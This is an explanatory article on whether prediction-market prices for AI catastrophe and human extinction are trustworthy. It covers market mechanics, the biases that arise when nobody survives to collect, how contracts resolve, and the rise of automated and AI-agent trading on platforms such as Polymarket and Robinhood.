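# Can prediction-market prices on existential risk be trusted when AI agents trade?

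## How a prediction market turns bets into a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Traders buy when they think the event is more likely than the price implies and sell when they think it is less likely, so the price serves as a running estimate of the event's probability. People use these markets to forecast elections, company earnings, wars and the weather. Monthly trading on the two largest, Polymarket and Kalshi, had reached nearly $24 billion by April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026).

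A catastrophe contract pays if a defined AI disaster, up to human extinction, happens by a stated date. Suppose one trades at 10 cents, and its traders include both people and AI agents, which are programs built on language models or similar systems that decide on and place trades without a person choosing each one. A newspaper could report the price as a 10% chance of catastrophe. Whether a reader should believe that figure depends on how the trades produced it, who had the money to move it, and what those traders wanted.

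### Shares, orders and the displayed price

On Polymarket, $1 creates one YES share and one NO share. After the event, the holder of the winning share can redeem it for $1 and the losing share is worth nothing, according to Polymarket. Because the pair always pays $1, the two prices should add up to $1. If a YES share trades at 10 cents, a NO share should trade at 90 cents.

A trader who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% expects a YES share to return 20 cents on average, so expects to gain 10 cents by buying at 10. A trader who thinks the chance is 4% expects a NO share to return 96 cents on average, so expects to gain 6 cents by buying at 90. The first trader's purchases push the YES price up, and the second's push it down.

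Buyers and sellers meet in an order book, a list of open offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks). The trader who places an offer in the book is the maker, and the trader who accepts it is the taker. The displayed probability is usually the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask, but Polymarket shows the last traded price when the gap exceeds 10 cents. A catastrophe contract with a best bid of 6 cents and a best ask of 14 would display 10%, although nobody in the book is offering to trade at 10 cents. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach found much wider gaps on Polymarket for low-probability outcomes, so the displayed figure is least exact in the range where catastrophe contracts trade.

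Even a tight price need not equal the average trader's belief. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a paper on Polymarket prices, notes that this depends on traders' budgets and preferences. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, derived the conditions under which prices represent subjective probabilities before using prices to measure earnings expectations. Suppose every trader sizes bets to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, a standard rule for a careful gambler. The price then settles at the average belief weighted by money. If one account holds $9,000 and puts the probability at 5%, while ten accounts hold $100 each and put it at 55%, the price is 10 cents, even though the average belief across accounts is about 50%.

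If the large account belongs to an AI agent, the price is mostly that agent's opinion.

### Paying for a forecast: the logarithmic market scoring rule

An order book needs someone on the other side of each trade, and on obscure questions there may be nobody. Traders in an order book can only win what other traders lose, so a rational trader who receives an offer should wonder what the other side knows. In theory, this reasoning leads to no trades at all, a result that *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) traces to the "no-trade theorem" of 1982. The market therefore needs money from traders who are willing to keep trading at a loss or from a sponsor who wants the forecast.

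In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson proposed market scoring rules, which let a sponsor pay each trader according to how much the trader's change to the probability improved the forecast. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one if they agree to pay the previous forecaster's score. In return, they receive a score for the new probability.

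The best-known version, the logarithmic market scoring rule or LMSR, uses the natural logarithm as the score. A trader who moves the probability from p to p′ receives

b·ln(p′/p) if the event happens, and

b·ln((1−p′)/(1−p)) if it does not,

where b is a number that the sponsor chooses. One of the two amounts is always negative, so each change is a bet. With b set at $100, moving a catastrophe contract from 10% to 20% wins $69.31 if the catastrophe happens and loses $11.78 if it does not. The same bet can take the form of shares: the trader pays an automated market maker $11.78 for about 81 YES shares, at a price that climbs from 10 to 20 cents during the purchase.

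Now consider a trader who believes the true chance is q. The expected profit from a move to p′ is

b·[q·ln(p′/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−p′)/(1−p))].

Expected profit changes with p′ at the rate b·(q−p′)/(p′(1−p′)), which is positive when p′ is below q, zero when p′ equals q and negative when p′ is above q. Expected profit is therefore highest when the trader moves the price to exactly q. In the example, a trader who believes the probability is 20% expects to earn $4.44 by moving the price from 10% to 20%. Stopping at 15% reduces the expected profit to $3.54, and going to 30% reduces it to $1.87. Going to 40% gives an expected loss of $4.71.

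The sponsor's loss is limited. Each trader's payment cancels the previous trader's score, so the loss depends only on the market's opening and closing probabilities. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the number of trades in between makes no difference. The sponsor loses the most when traders push the probability of the outcome that occurs to 100%. If the market opened at 50%, that loss is b·ln(1/0.5), or b·ln 2, which is $69.31 when b is $100. Opening at 10% raises the maximum loss to b·ln 10, about $230, in the unlikely event that the catastrophe happens. A sponsor who believes the probability is 10% should still open there, because the expected loss is lower than it would be at 50%. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) treats this loss as the cost of gathering information.

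The value of b also sets how much money it takes to move the price. Raising the price from 10% to 50% costs about $59 when b is $100 and about $5,900 when b is $10,000. Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science": if b is too small, a few purchases swing the price wildly, and if it is too large, even heavy trading hardly moves it.

The subsidy seems to help where trade is scarce. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared LMSR markets with order-book markets and found the LMSR forecasts more accurate, especially on questions that drew little activity. One drawback for readers is that an automated maker can display a number before anyone has traded. In *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov wrote that a new market on which organisation would build an AI that wiped out humanity was still empty and its probabilities meaningless.

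The proof of honesty relies on several assumptions that are doubtful for a catastrophe contract. One is that a dollar is worth the same to the trader whether or not the event happens, which is false if the event kills everyone who could collect. Another is that the trader has no outside incentive, meaning the trader gains or loses from the price or the event only through the contract's payout. Chen, Gao and colleagues study what happens when one trader has such an incentive in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*.

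The trader must also trade only once. Someone who can return may bluff by pushing the price the wrong way, letting others follow, and then profiting from the correction. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, found that the incentive to bluff depends on the kind of information traders hold. When the truth already exists and each trader has separate noisy evidence of it, as when buyers of a product each see whether their own copy breaks, betting honestly from the start is the only equilibrium. When the traders' private facts make up the outcome, as votes make up an election result, honest betting is no longer an equilibrium. AI risk plausibly involves both kinds of information. Evidence about how dangerous existing systems are resembles the first, while a laboratory's private plans are closer to the second.

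### Why a price can be accurate when most traders are not

Large real-money markets mostly operate without a sponsor, and their outside money comes from losing traders. This changes the usual explanation of why prices are accurate, which is that a crowd's errors cancel out, so more traders should mean a better price. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram reports a study, conducted with co-authors at London Business School and Yale, that contradicts this explanation.

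The study covered 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, about $13.8 billion in trades and 98,906 events from 2023 to 2025. Profit alone is a poor sign of skill because, with so many accounts, some will get rich by luck. The economists therefore simulated each account's trading 10,000 times, replacing judgement with chance, and checked whether the real record beat the simulations. They classed 3.14% of accounts as skilled (quoted in Wilkins, *If You Bet on Polymarket*). A further 0.1% were market makers, accounts that make money by posting offers for others to accept (LeCompte, *Wisdom of a Few?*).

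These few accounts were responsible for most price discovery, the process by which new information reaches the price. Their trades predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome, and they reacted first to news. Together they took over 30% of total profits, while 67% of accounts were classed as unlucky or unskilled losers, according to The Jerusalem Post.

The skill looks real, since 44% of the accounts that qualified as skilled in one sample of events qualified again in a separate sample, compared with roughly 10% in a parallel test of mutual funds. Only 12% of the biggest winners by profit beat the luck benchmark. The method cannot distinguish analysis from inside knowledge, because a trader with leaked information would pass the same test.

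When uninformed traders buy YES at too high a price, informed traders can profit by selling it, and they keep selling until the price falls to a level where no profit is left. The losses of the uninformed majority therefore reward the informed minority for correcting the price.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that, in Kalshi's records, users with more than 5,000 trades made up 0.2% of users and 78.7% of dollar volume. They earned 1.5% on the money they traded, while users who traded exactly once lost 55.9%.

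Big or busy accounts are not necessarily informed, though. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of wallets on Polymarket account for 79.2% of the money. Yet Gomez-Cram and co-authors attribute most of the trading volume to the uninformed majority, so a good deal of that money probably belongs to unskilled traders. The Pew Research Center analysis found that the typical Polymarket account with at least 1,000 trades in six weeks lost around $140.

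All these counts are rough because, as *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out, one person may run several wallets and several people may share one. Some volume is also wash trading, in which related accounts trade with each other to simulate activity. Researchers at Columbia University have estimated how much, but they stress that their methods are not definitive (Fortune, 2025).

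The share of accounts that are AI agents therefore matters fairly little for the contract at 10 cents. A thousand agents making small uninformed bets could leave the price as accurate as before, or even improve it by giving skilled traders more to win. But a handful of agents among the accounts that set the price could make it much more accurate if they trade on information, or much less accurate if they trade on something else. The economists' method can't identify the skilled accounts on this question, because it requires a record of resolved events.

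### Three senses of a trustworthy price

People who call a prediction market trustworthy often mean that it is calibrated. For example, about one in ten of the contracts that trade at 10 cents should pay out. To check this, an analyst needs many resolved contracts, groups them by price, and compares each group's price with the share that resolved YES. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* reproduces Vincent Luczkow's analysis of this kind for the play-money site Manifold.

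Prediction-market prices can be well calibrated without being informative. According to the Jerusalem Post, more than 73% of prediction-market questions resolve NO. Pricing every YES contract at about 27 cents would therefore be close to perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help readers tell which events were more likely than others.

A reader of one contract needs its price to be informative about that event, so it should move with the evidence and separate the cases that will happen from those that won't. Polymarket's earnings contracts do this fairly well. According to Gomez-Cram, they pointed to the right outcome 78% of the time one day before the announcement, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Readers can occasionally check a single price against an outside estimate. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports a 34% chance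 on Polymarket and 32% on Kalshi that 2026 would be the hottest year on record, compared with 28% in a climate scientist's own projection.

Prices can also fail to reflect information that somebody already has. Before the US-Israeli strike on Iran of February 28, 2026, six new Polymarket wallets bought YES shares on a strike for as little as 10 cents. Mitts and Ofir report in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* that 71 minutes before the news broke, the implied probability was still only 17%. Those prices may have been reasonable given what the public knew, but they were a poor guide to what was about to happen.

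In the last sense of trust, a price can be wrong but still useful if the reader knows whether it is too high or too low. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found that, among more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, low-priced ones win far less often than their buyers need to break even. A low price there therefore tends to overstate the chance of the event, and a reader can adjust it downward. A reader can't make such a correction when two biases of unknown size push the price in opposite directions, and a catastrophe contract can have biases that the platform's other contracts don't.

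Calibration is the most commonly checked of the three, but nobody can check it for an event that happens at most once. If a hundred separate contracts trade at 10 cents, about ten should pay out; if only one does, the prices were too high. A single contract resolves only once, and either outcome is compatible with a 10% price. A Kalshi contract on German COVID cases traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, then resolved YES. That alone would prove little, since 3% events do happen. The criticism in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* is stronger because the series had several big misses.

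Forecasts of a catastrophe are harder to judge by outcomes. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, and the catastrophe does not happen. The first gave that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second 0.99, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of only 1.1. Ten one-year contracts in a row, all ending in NO, would raise the factor to about 2.6. A YES would favour the first forecaster by ten to one, but if the event is human extinction, nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts.

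Real forecasts already disagree by more than this. Accrue listed Manifold's market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 at 14%, with 814 traders. On Metaculus, where people forecast without betting, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) covers a broader event, which should be at least as likely because wiping out humanity would also bring the population below 5,000. Yet the 76 forecasters there gave it 2%. If neither event happens before 2100, that will favour 2% over 14% by a factor of about 1.14.

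## Why catastrophe prices mislead even with only human traders

The Manifold and Metaculus forecasts could differ even if they were based on the same evidence about AI. People who expect extinction have little reason to buy YES shares that nobody will be alive to redeem, which lowers the price of a catastrophe contract. The price can also stay too high, because people who don't expect extinction may have to wait decades to profit from betting against it. Both problems arise without any AI agents in the market.

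### What a dollar is worth afterwards

Suppose a trader believes that the catastrophe has probability q. Let v be the value to that trader of a dollar after the catastrophe, compared with a dollar if it never happens. Someone who buys a YES share at price p gains 1 − p dollars if the catastrophe happens, each worth v, and otherwise loses p dollars. The expected gain is

qv(1 − p) − (1 − q)p.

The trader keeps buying while this is positive, and stops when the price reaches

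p = qv/(qv + 1 − q).

If v is 1, the trader stops at q and the price reveals the belief. If q is 10% and a dollar afterwards is worth only a tenth as much, the trader stops at 1.1 cents. This trader would happily buy NO shares at 98 cents while believing that they have a 10% chance of becoming worthless. If v is zero, as it is for anyone the catastrophe kills, the trader won't buy YES at any price. A sponsor can't fix this with a larger subsidy, because under the LMSR the same trader does best by moving the price to the same 1.1%, whatever the value of b. (An up-front bet, in which the person who expects the catastrophe receives the money first, avoids the problem.)

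Under the general rule in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, a trader is indifferent between buying and selling when the price of each outcome equals its probability times the value of one more dollar in that outcome, rescaled so that the prices add up to 1. In that paper, the value of a dollar depends only on how many dollars the trader has, but after a catastrophe a trader could have the same bank balance and nothing to buy with it.

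A disaster that people survive can raise v above 1. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on climate engineering and asset prices, applies the economist Robert Barro's 2006 model of rare disasters to the sudden end of a climate-engineering programme. An extra dollar matters more to people when such an event makes them poorer, so investors price the event as if it were more likely than it is. In the model, the adjustment is the fraction of consumption that remains, raised to the power −γ, where γ measures aversion to risk. If a disaster cut consumption by 30% and γ were 3, v would be about 2.9, and a 10% risk would trade at about 24 cents because people would buy YES shares as insurance.

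| Value of a dollar afterwards (v) | Where a trader who believes 10% stops buying | Belief of a trader who stops buying at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cents | none |
| 0.1 | 1.1 cents | 53% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 cents | 18% |
| 1 | 10 cents | 10% |
| 3 | 25 cents | 3.6% |

A reader who sees a price of 10 cents therefore needs to know v to work out what the traders believe, and v differs between traders. A commenter on *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* who lives in Australia expected the Australian government to keep functioning after a nuclear war better than almost any other. A YES share on nuclear war should be worth more to this commenter than to most traders, but the share pays in US dollars, which might buy very little by then.

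### Money that nobody can touch for ten years

Waiting creates a bias in the other direction. Suppose a contract runs for ten years, a trader puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere. A NO share will then pay 99 cents on average, but only after ten years, so it is worth

0.99/1.04¹⁰ ≈ 67 cents

today. Someone who means to hold the share to the end won't pay more. If enthusiastic buyers have pushed YES up to 33 cents, this trader has no reason to bet against them, despite believing that the price is 33 times too high. The trader won't buy YES either unless it falls below 0.7 cents. Anywhere between those two prices, the trader's opinion has no effect on the market.

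The size of the gap depends mostly on when the contract ends. For a one-year contract, the same trader would tolerate a YES price of at most about 5 cents. For a contract that ends in 2100, a NO share is worth less than 6 cents today, so YES could stay at 94 cents.

The bias from a low v does not cancel this one. Traders who place no value on money after extinction can ignore the 1% risk to a NO share, but they still have to wait ten years for the dollar, so they would pay 68 cents for the share instead of 67. They would not trade an extinction contract at any YES price up to about 32 cents.

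The cost of waiting for a contract to resolve limits how far traders will push an inflated price back down, but it doesn't explain why the price rose in the first place. Kalshi's records show that people generally overpay for low-priced contracts, and some may buy YES on AI risk to express worry or draw attention to the price.

Kalshi and Polymarket have begun to pay interest on open positions, which Polymarket describes as a way to "keep long-term pricing accurate". If the platform pays 4% on the full value of the position, the trader in the example loses nothing by waiting and will again pay up to 99 cents for NO. But *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) points out that the platforms pay about as much as a savings account or a Treasury bill, and many traders expect to earn more elsewhere. Someone who expects 8% a year elsewhere and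 receives 4% from the platform would pay about 68 cents, almost the same as the starting price in the example. The platforms also calculate interest on the current market value of a position, so a NO holder earns less interest whenever a scare pushes down the price of NO.

Polymarket pays its 4% only on selected markets. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) argues that such payments help most where a trader's whole stake stays locked. They are less necessary in Polymarket's negRisk markets, which group several competing outcomes and let traders convert some of their shares to free up money. Traders can't do this with a contract on a single YES-or-NO question.

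A trader can also sell early, but this pays off only if the mispricing shrinks soon. Someone who buys NO at 67 cents and sells after three years must find a buyer willing to wait seven more. That buyer would pay about 75 cents, which gives the seller the same 4% a year as a savings account. If YES instead fell from 33 to 20 cents within a year, the NO holder could sell at 80 cents and make 19%. Whether a trader decides to correct the price therefore depends on when other traders are likely to change their minds.

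### Armstrong's asymmetry

Stuart Armstrong's *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* considers how betting markets could take existential risk into account. (Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to choose policies by betting on their effects.) Armstrong thinks that people are very irrational about such risks and that the market does little to correct them. People who greatly overestimate a risk and bet on it gradually lose their money, but those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, and even then only if somebody enforces the bets. He considers this a larger problem than dead people being unable to collect, since many existential risks would leave survivors or take time to kill everyone, as a nuclear winter might, and Hanson has suggested betting with tickets to refuges.

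Two traders who start with equal money and trade a series of one-year extinction contracts illustrate the effect. One puts the annual risk at 10% and the other at 1%. Both size their bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, and both bet as if YES would pay out. The price starts at 5.5 cents, the average of their estimates weighted by money. If the first year passes without a catastrophe, the worried trader loses 4.8% of their money to the other. After ten such years, the worried trader holds 28% of the combined money and the price has fallen to 3.5 cents.

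That fall is reasonable in itself, because a statistician who began with equal confidence in the two estimates would also lean towards the lower one after ten quiet years, and by the same amount. But if 10% was right all along, ten quiet years would still happen 35% of the time, and money would then have moved to the trader who was wrong. In an ordinary market, the next YES would reverse this at once and leave the trader who estimated 10% with 79% of the money, but that cannot happen if YES means human extinction.

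Armstrong's argument applies best to contracts that end soon and repeat often, because "gradually" losing money requires regular settlement. Someone who pays too much for YES on a contract that ends in 2100 won't lose the stake at settlement until then, so a single long contract does little to discourage either error. Traders who underestimate the risk can also lose money before any disaster. If alarming news lifts the price of YES from 3 cents to 10, anyone who sold at 3 has a loss on paper, and anyone who bought at 3 can sell and spend the profit. But that profit depends on what later buyers will pay. If none of them could value a payout after extinction, the last buyer would be left with a worthless share, and traders who foresaw that would refuse to buy. Resale works only if some buyers ignore this reasoning or want YES shares for another reason.

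Armstrong's own suggestion was to bet on near misses, such as nuclear accidents, where repeated settlement would punish optimists and pessimists alike.

### The contracts that exist

Neither of the two big real-money platforms appears to list a contract on human extinction. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that this is in large part because everyone could buy NO for a guaranteed profit. That may explain why few people would buy YES, but the profit would be poor if it took decades to arrive. Platforms also have their reputations to consider. According to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*, Polymarket once listed a contract on the detonation of a nuclear weapon and removed it within hours, even though it had drawn nearly $1 million in trading.

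A Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of October 2026 may be the closest thing to a real-money price on AI safety. It stood at 40% on October 10, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026), which gives neither the number of traders nor the size of their orders. A company can pause training for many reasons, so even an accurate price would be weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe.

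Manifold lets users create their own questions, so it has many catastrophe contracts, all in its play money, mana. Most are tiny. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* had 7 traders and 605 mana in trades. Manifold's *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident*, which asks about an accident with 500 deaths by 2028, had 6 traders and 103 mana. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, on the date by which such an AI will have killed a million people, had 8 traders and 338 mana. On Metaculus, the question with the largest following concerns extinction from any cause, which jzima posted in 2017 as *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*

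| Question | Source | Probability | People | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Accrue (Manifold) | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |
| AI kills over 5% of humans within three months, before 2030 | Manifold | 5% | 7 | March 2025 |
| AI accident kills 500 people before 2028 | Manifold | 21% | 6 | March 2025 |
| Rogue AI kills a million people before 2100 | Manifold | 78% | 8 | February 2026 |
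| Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | jzima (Metaculus) | 1% | about 1,800 | October 2025 |

The 78% is the sum of the prices for each range of dates. The remaining 22% is the price of "Never", which can't pay out until 2100. Anyone who thinks 22% is far too low would have to bet mana they could use on other questions and leave it tied up for more than seventy years.

With so few traders, nobody keeps the prices consistent with one another. The same rogue-AI contract, on a million deaths before 2030, stood at only 3%, while the contract on the deaths of 5% of humanity, about 400 million people, stood at 5%. The gap might be explained by the different dates of the two prices or by the contracts' different definitions, but it could equally be that no one has compared them.

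The contract on AI wiping out humanity has far more activity. Accrue shows $4.2 million in volume, although the currency is mana. Volume counts every trade since the contract opened, so it doesn't show how much mana it would take to move the price now. It also doesn't show that traders expect to profit. A commenter on Kendiukhov's list of doom markets called many of them "mana-weighted polls", since the traders can't benefit from a YES. Under the formula above, such a contract should trade at zero if its traders cared only about the payout. The 14% price must come at least partly from people who buy YES for other reasons and from others who are reluctant to buy NO and wait until 2100 to collect their mana.

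Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so waiting for a question to resolve costs them nothing, but their points, like a payout, are worthless to them if humanity goes extinct. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking comment under a question on extinction by 2100. The comment recommends entering the lowest possible probability, because that earns the most points if humanity survives and nobody will care about the score if it doesn't.

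The method of combining forecasts can matter as much as the incentives. In January 2025, lbiii's question on whether AI will reduce the population below 5,000 had 44 forecasters. Their median, which was displayed as the community forecast, was 1%. Their mean was 19.1%, so a few must have entered very high probabilities. A betting price behaves more like an average weighted by money, so with equal stakes the same 44 people could have produced a price near 19%. Part of the gap between Metaculus and Manifold may therefore come from comparing a median with something closer to a mean.

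Metaculus forecasts also conflict with one another. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* recorded a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100, while a set of other questions implied a 12% chance of losing more than 95% of the population. A later Metaculus forecast gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, which is roughly a 95% loss. Multiplying the 12% by the 22% gives about a 2.7% chance of extinction, nine times the direct forecast. The figures come from different dates, but the gap seems too wide for that to explain all of it. On Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, a commenter chained together five Metaculus forecasts about advanced AI and got a 3.6% chance of extinction within the decade, when Metaculus's direct forecast for extinction by 2100 was 1.4%. The commenter admitted that the questions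 did not fit together exactly.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A price estimates the chance that whoever settles the contract will declare YES, which can differ from the chance of the event. Suppose the true risk is 1%. If the event happens, the judges recognise it 80% of the time, and if it doesn't, there is a 5% chance that something else meets the wording. The fair price of a contract that pays $1 is then 0.8 cents plus 4.95 cents, or nearly 6 cents. Most of that comes from the chance of a false alarm, which can outweigh the true risk when an event is rare, even if the wording is only slightly ambiguous.

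One contract on Manifold resolves YES if people blame AI for at least 1,000 deaths by 2035. Its creator has ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars count if they add up to 1,000 over the years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. The contract could therefore resolve YES because of a technology that saved lives overall. Borderline cases depend on the good-faith judgement of the creator or the site's moderators.

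Narrow wording has the opposite effect. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control* covers incidents documented by the end of 2026 and requires at least $100 million in damage directly attributable to the AI system's uncontrolled behaviour. It settles NO if people misused the system or if it was working as designed, even if the design was harmful. The rogue-AI contract excludes incidents whose operators knew the risks and ignored them. A disaster at a laboratory that had published warnings about its own system might therefore not count, although many readers would assume the price includes it.

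The 2030 extinction contract settles NO if at least one human is alive on January 1, 2030. Its terms do not state when it settles YES, and a participant who explained the intended meaning could not promise that anyone would be able to settle it that way. The same participant noted that YES holders could collect their mana if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, because the contract's definition covers only biological humans.

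Real-money platforms have formal procedures for settling contracts, but these still involve judgement. A member of staff decides at Kalshi, according to *Mantic Monday*. On Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and those on the losing side forfeit some of what they staked. Thousands of contracts are settled each month, so some outcomes will depend on an odd reading of the rules.

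An event can also happen without YES holders receiving their dollar. Kalshi had a contract on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of office by a given date. When reports emerged that he had been killed, many traders expected a YES. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes how Kalshi instead settled at the last price before his death, under an exception in its rules. Trading on the contract had reached about $21.7 million. Anyone who read the earlier price as the chance that he would leave office missed that exception, and a contract on a disaster with many deaths could easily contain a similar one.

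### Disasters that leave someone to pay

Most catastrophes would not cause extinction, and contracts on survivable disasters should avoid the worst of this problem. If an AI disaster killed a million people, banks and courts would still function, YES holders would collect, and v might even exceed 1.

How much of the risk it would cover depends on how often a large AI disaster would stop short of killing nearly everyone. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites a Metaculus forecast that an extreme AI disaster, if one happened, would have a 50% chance of wiping out most of humanity. The lower and upper quantiles of the individual forecasts were 15% and 87.5%.

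Suppose an extreme disaster has a probability of 10%, and half of such disasters leave no one able to collect. If a dollar keeps its value in the other half, v averages 0.5 and the price should be 5.3 cents. If a dollar is worth a tenth as much to the survivors, the price falls to 0.6 cents. If they need money so badly that a dollar is worth three times as much to them, the price rises to 14 cents. The possibility of survival keeps the price above zero, but the same 10% probability can produce prices that differ by a factor of more than twenty.

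People who expect AI to kill everyone think that little of the danger lies in catastrophes humanity would survive. A commenter on the contract about 5% of humanity, apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, argued that most cases in which AI kills that many people are cases in which it kills everyone. The contract could pay only if AI killed half a billion people "without disrupting Manifold settlement", which the commenter thought unlikely. Another user asked what would make AI jump from killing no one to killing everyone. If AI disasters resemble wars and epidemics, with many small ones for each enormous one, then contracts on survivable disasters cover a good deal of the danger and settle often enough for traders to learn from them. If a system able to kill half a billion people could usually kill everyone, those contracts mostly measure a different risk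 from extinction.

The speed of a catastrophe also matters, because a slower one gives traders more time to use their winnings. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* describes a button that launches every nuclear weapon three weeks after a president presses it. A contract on whether the president will press the button would pay out before anyone died, so traders would have to take it seriously, at least if they could find a use for the money in three weeks.

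The same post shows that the distortion also affects contracts that don't mention catastrophe. A trader who ignores outcomes in which everyone is dead will price any event at its probability given that humanity survives. This makes events that reduce the risk of extinction look more likely than they are. The post's example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would interrupt the supply of advanced chips and so delay dangerous AI. If the chance of extinction that year were 3%, or 0.2% if the invasion happened, a contract that should be priced at 9 cents would be priced at about 9.3 cents, a difference too small to notice. If the risks were 30% and 10%, the price would be 29% too high.

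For an AI disaster that some people might survive, the correction goes the other way and is much larger, as in the fall from 10 cents to 5.3 cents. A reader could undo it only with an estimate of how often such disasters end in extinction. A prediction market can't supply that estimate, because nobody would be alive to collect on a YES contract if extinction happened.

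## Which AI agents trade, and what they may want besides profit

Software already places most trades on Polymarket. Human traders can die in a catastrophe, and they have other uses for their money while they wait for a contract to settle, but neither is necessarily true of software. Most of it seems to follow fixed rules and has no opinion about AI risk. But since early 2026, several companies have released products that let AI agents trade for ordinary customers, and these agents could have their own opinions, instructions and aims.

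### How much of the trading is automated

Polymarket's trades settle on a public blockchain, so anyone can see when a wallet trades, but not who or what controls it. *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the data company Bitquery, examined 1.65 billion trades by 2.3 million wallets from September 2025 to mid-August 2026. It classed a wallet as a machine if, in any month, the wallet placed orders in every hour of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders, a pattern hardly anyone could produce by hand.

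About 0.5% of wallets met this test. They placed 63% of the trades but accounted for 28% of the money, so their average trade was less than a quarter the size of everyone else's. In August 2026, trades with a machine on at least one side made up 49% of the money traded, up from about a quarter a year earlier.

Machines are much more active in markets that are about to settle:

| Time left before the market settled | Money traded | Machines' share |
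|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | $5.1 billion | 55% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | $1.4 billion | 31% |
| An hour to a day | $16.2 billion | 26% |
| A day to a week | $3.5 billion | 19% |
| More than a week | $3.9 billion | 16% |
| Still open when the record ended | $4.0 billion | 22% |

A contract on AI catastrophe by 2030 or 2100 belongs in the last two rows. Bitquery attributes the pattern to automation, which it says makes traders faster but doesn't improve their judgement. A program can read the price of bitcoin on another exchange and trade before a person notices the change, but no data feed gives it a similar advantage on human extinction.

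But the low figures for slow markets may be partly due to the test. It would count an AI agent as an ordinary trader if the agent read the week's AI news every Sunday and then placed one order, and agents have little reason to trade long-dated contracts more often than that. Bitquery describes its figures as minimums for this reason. A looser version of the test, based on when trades were completed, flags wallets with 44% of the money, though some may belong to people whose large orders kept filling while they slept.

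Automation does not guarantee profit either. In markets that opened and settled within nine days in August, 34% of machine wallets finished ahead after fees, compared with 38% of other wallets. *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a review that judged 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable wallets to be bots. These findings are compatible because Bitquery found machines overrepresented among the big losers as well as the big winners, and a ranking of the most profitable wallets leaves out the losers.

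### Rule-following bots and AI agents

A typical bot buys a YES share and a NO share whenever the two together cost less than $1, which guarantees a profit. Others exploit delays in price updates. Chepkova describes a wallet that reportedly turned about $300 into more than $400,000 within a month by trading 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts before Polymarket's prices caught up with those on other exchanges.

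These bots would keep the YES and NO prices of a catastrophe contract consistent with each other. They might also copy a price from one platform to another, including any error in it. But they don't estimate the risk, so they would not make a mistaken price more accurate.

An AI agent can read a laboratory's safety report, form a view and trade on it. David Minarsch, a co-founder of Valory, told an interviewer that Polystrat is an "autonomous AI agent" that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user.

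In May 2026, the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account (Robinhood, 2026). At first, the agents could trade only shares in companies. Robinhood listed event contracts, its term for prediction-market contracts, as "coming soon". Under Robinhood's terms, it does not supervise or audit the agents, and customers bear the risk of their orders.

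In September, Robinhood announced an agent built into its app. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), it is meant for all of the company's roughly 29 million customers, who can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers had already opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents under the earlier scheme. Roberts writes that agents were transacting almost 30 million times a day, but Robinhood said in its announcement that they "use Robinhood's tools" that often, which presumably includes looking up prices. Customers must approve each trade by default, but they can turn this setting off. Roberts adds that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents, and that it is unclear who would be legally liable if one went wrong.

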